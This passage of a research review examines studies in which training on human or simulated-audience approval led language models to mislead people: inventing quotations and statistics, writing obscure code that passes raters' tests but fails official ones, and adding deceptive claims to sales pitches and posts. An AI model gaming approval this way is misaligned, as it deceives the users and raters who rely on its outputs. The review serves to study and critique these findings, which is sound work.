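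If the model's accuracy had stayed exactly the same, the changes in approval and in the raters' error rate would show whether the extra approvals went to right or wrong answers. In programming, both rose by about 14 points, so almost all of the extra approvals went to faulty programs. With the reward based on judgements of arguments, the raters' error rate rose by 15.6 points, to more than half of their judgements, but approval rose by only 6.0, so raters also rejected more right answers.

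The raters' comments show how the policies persuaded them. The trained question-answering policy invented quotations and statistics that seemed relevant, and argued consistently for one answer, whereas the original policy sometimes contradicted itself. The trained programming policy wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so raters relied more on their own simple tests. One of its programs passed every test a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but the rater found the fault because the code was laid out more clearly.

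Raters tried at least as hard with the trained policies, using the full three minutes on the questions and spending slightly longer on the trained policy's programs than on the original's. When Wen and colleagues trained policies on the true answers instead, accuracy improved and raters' false-positive rate rose much less than under the flawed rewards. This supports their view that the flawed rewards caused the problem. However, the question-answering policy in this control also gave unconvincing explanations, which left many raters unsure.

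### Criticism of the setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original study's code. They argue that many of the findings may be due largely to major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and very easy to game. When they corrected the problems in one experimental setting and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claims. They did not rerun the other settings, so those results remain unchecked rather than refuted. They also do not dispute that optimising for human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people.

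One weakness of Wen and colleagues' experiment is that the question-answering policy apparently could not read the passage. Their description of the training data lists the question and the two answers as inputs, but not the passage. Without it, a policy has little information beyond how plausible each answer sounds, so persuasion is the easiest way to earn more reward. The control run shows that some gain in accuracy was possible, but a model that could read the passage might have gained much more and invented less.

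The programming reward is also an imperfect substitute for approval. Its correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one rater and another. But rewarding a policy for passing two easy tests can train it to write programs that pass only easy tests, whether or not a person would approve them. The statistical evidence is also weakest for programming, with ten raters and a p-value of 0.049 for the rise in their error rates, compared with 0.003 in both question-answering settings.

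Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two kinds of task and did not vary the raters' ability. Their time limits also affect how widely the results apply, since three minutes is not enough to read a 5,000-token passage carefully. The results are most relevant to products where users judge answers quickly, as many do when they press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

### Messages that compete for an audience

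In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) based the reward on a simulated audience's choice between two messages that a model wrote about the same subject. The messages were sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates for the US Congress, or social-media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed the model to be persuasive but faithful to the source.

GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 characters. Each character read both messages, wrote some thoughts and chose one message. El and Zou then trained two models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the message most of the audience chose, along with the reasoning the model wrote before that message. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict the audience's thoughts, which may reveal why a message won.

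This is mild optimisation. A model that perfectly imitated the better of two messages would be equivalent to best-of-2 sampling, which has a KL divergence of about 0.19 nats from the original model and a maximum win rate of 67% against it. The measured win rates were between 50% and 58%.

El and Zou measured misbehaviour by asking GPT-4o a question about each of 1,024 new messages per task. For sales, they asked whether the pitch involved conduct likely to count as unfair or deceptive under US consumer law. For elections and social media, "disinformation" meant any number or quantitative claim that was not in the prompt. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article had reported at least 78. This definition includes true figures from other sources and excludes false claims without numbers. Other questions covered populist language and encouragement of dangerous acts.

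### The paired results and their base rates

The abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% increase in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains in sales, vote share and engagement are percentage points above a 50% win rate against the original model, so the "sales" are simulated choices between two pitches. The increases in deception and disinformation are relative to low starting rates.

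The first two pairs also combine results from different training runs. The table shows the runs behind all three pairs, with each gain next to the misbehaviour measured in the same run.

| Task | Model and training | Gain in win rate | Misbehaviour before and after | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.3 points | 2.28%, 2.41% | 5.7% |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 5.9 points | 2.28%, 2.60% | 14.0% |
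| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 4.9 points | 5.08%, 6.41% | 26.2% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.4 points | 5.70%, 6.97% | 22.3% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 7.5 points | 1.66%, 4.79% | 188.6% |

The 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing amounts to about three extra pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o graded the messages three times, and in two rounds the rates before and after training were identical. The 22.3% increase in election disinformation is about 13 extra statements, little more than one standard error if the messages are treated as independent. The social-media result is much stronger, as flagged posts rose from about 17 before training to about 49 after. But on the same task, Llama's disinformation rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53% with text feedback, even though its win rate rose by 2.4 points.

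Misbehaviour increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, which is better evidence of a general tendency than any one of the small increases. The small rates are uncertain because GPT-4o makes errors. People checked 20 messages for each question and agreed with GPT-4o on 18 for four of the questions and on 16 for the one about dangerous encouragement. This check is too small to rule out that GPT-4o wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, which would account for much of a 2% rate.

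El and Zou did not report a control in which the model learned from randomly chosen messages, so some of the change could come from fine-tuning the model on its own writing rather than from the audience's preferences.

### What a simulated audience cannot check

The simulated voters and customers included film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an actor from *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members described only by age, sex, education, income, and whether they lived in a city or the countryside. The gains in win rate were similar or larger. On average, populist language increased by 19.3% and misrepresentation in sales by 18.0%, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of dangerous acts fell slightly. How much misbehaviour the competition produces therefore depends on the audience.

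A test with people confirmed one of the gains. In 925 choices between product descriptions, participants preferred those from Llama trained with text feedback 56.2% of the time, close to the 55.9% in simulation. The choices came from only 38 people and 49 pairs of descriptions, so they are less independent than the reported p-value of 0.00016 requires. The test also measured only which descriptions people preferred, not whether false claims influenced their choices.

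The simulated audience chose between messages without seeing the source, so a pitch that made up a silicone case for a watch was not penalised for it, and could win if the detail sounded attractive. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication, which might reduce the effect. But people can only do this if they have the time and information to check, which Wen and colleagues' raters often lacked.

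El and Zou also tried to train GPT-4o-mini itself through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The service rejected the election task as unsafe but allowed the sales and social-media tasks.
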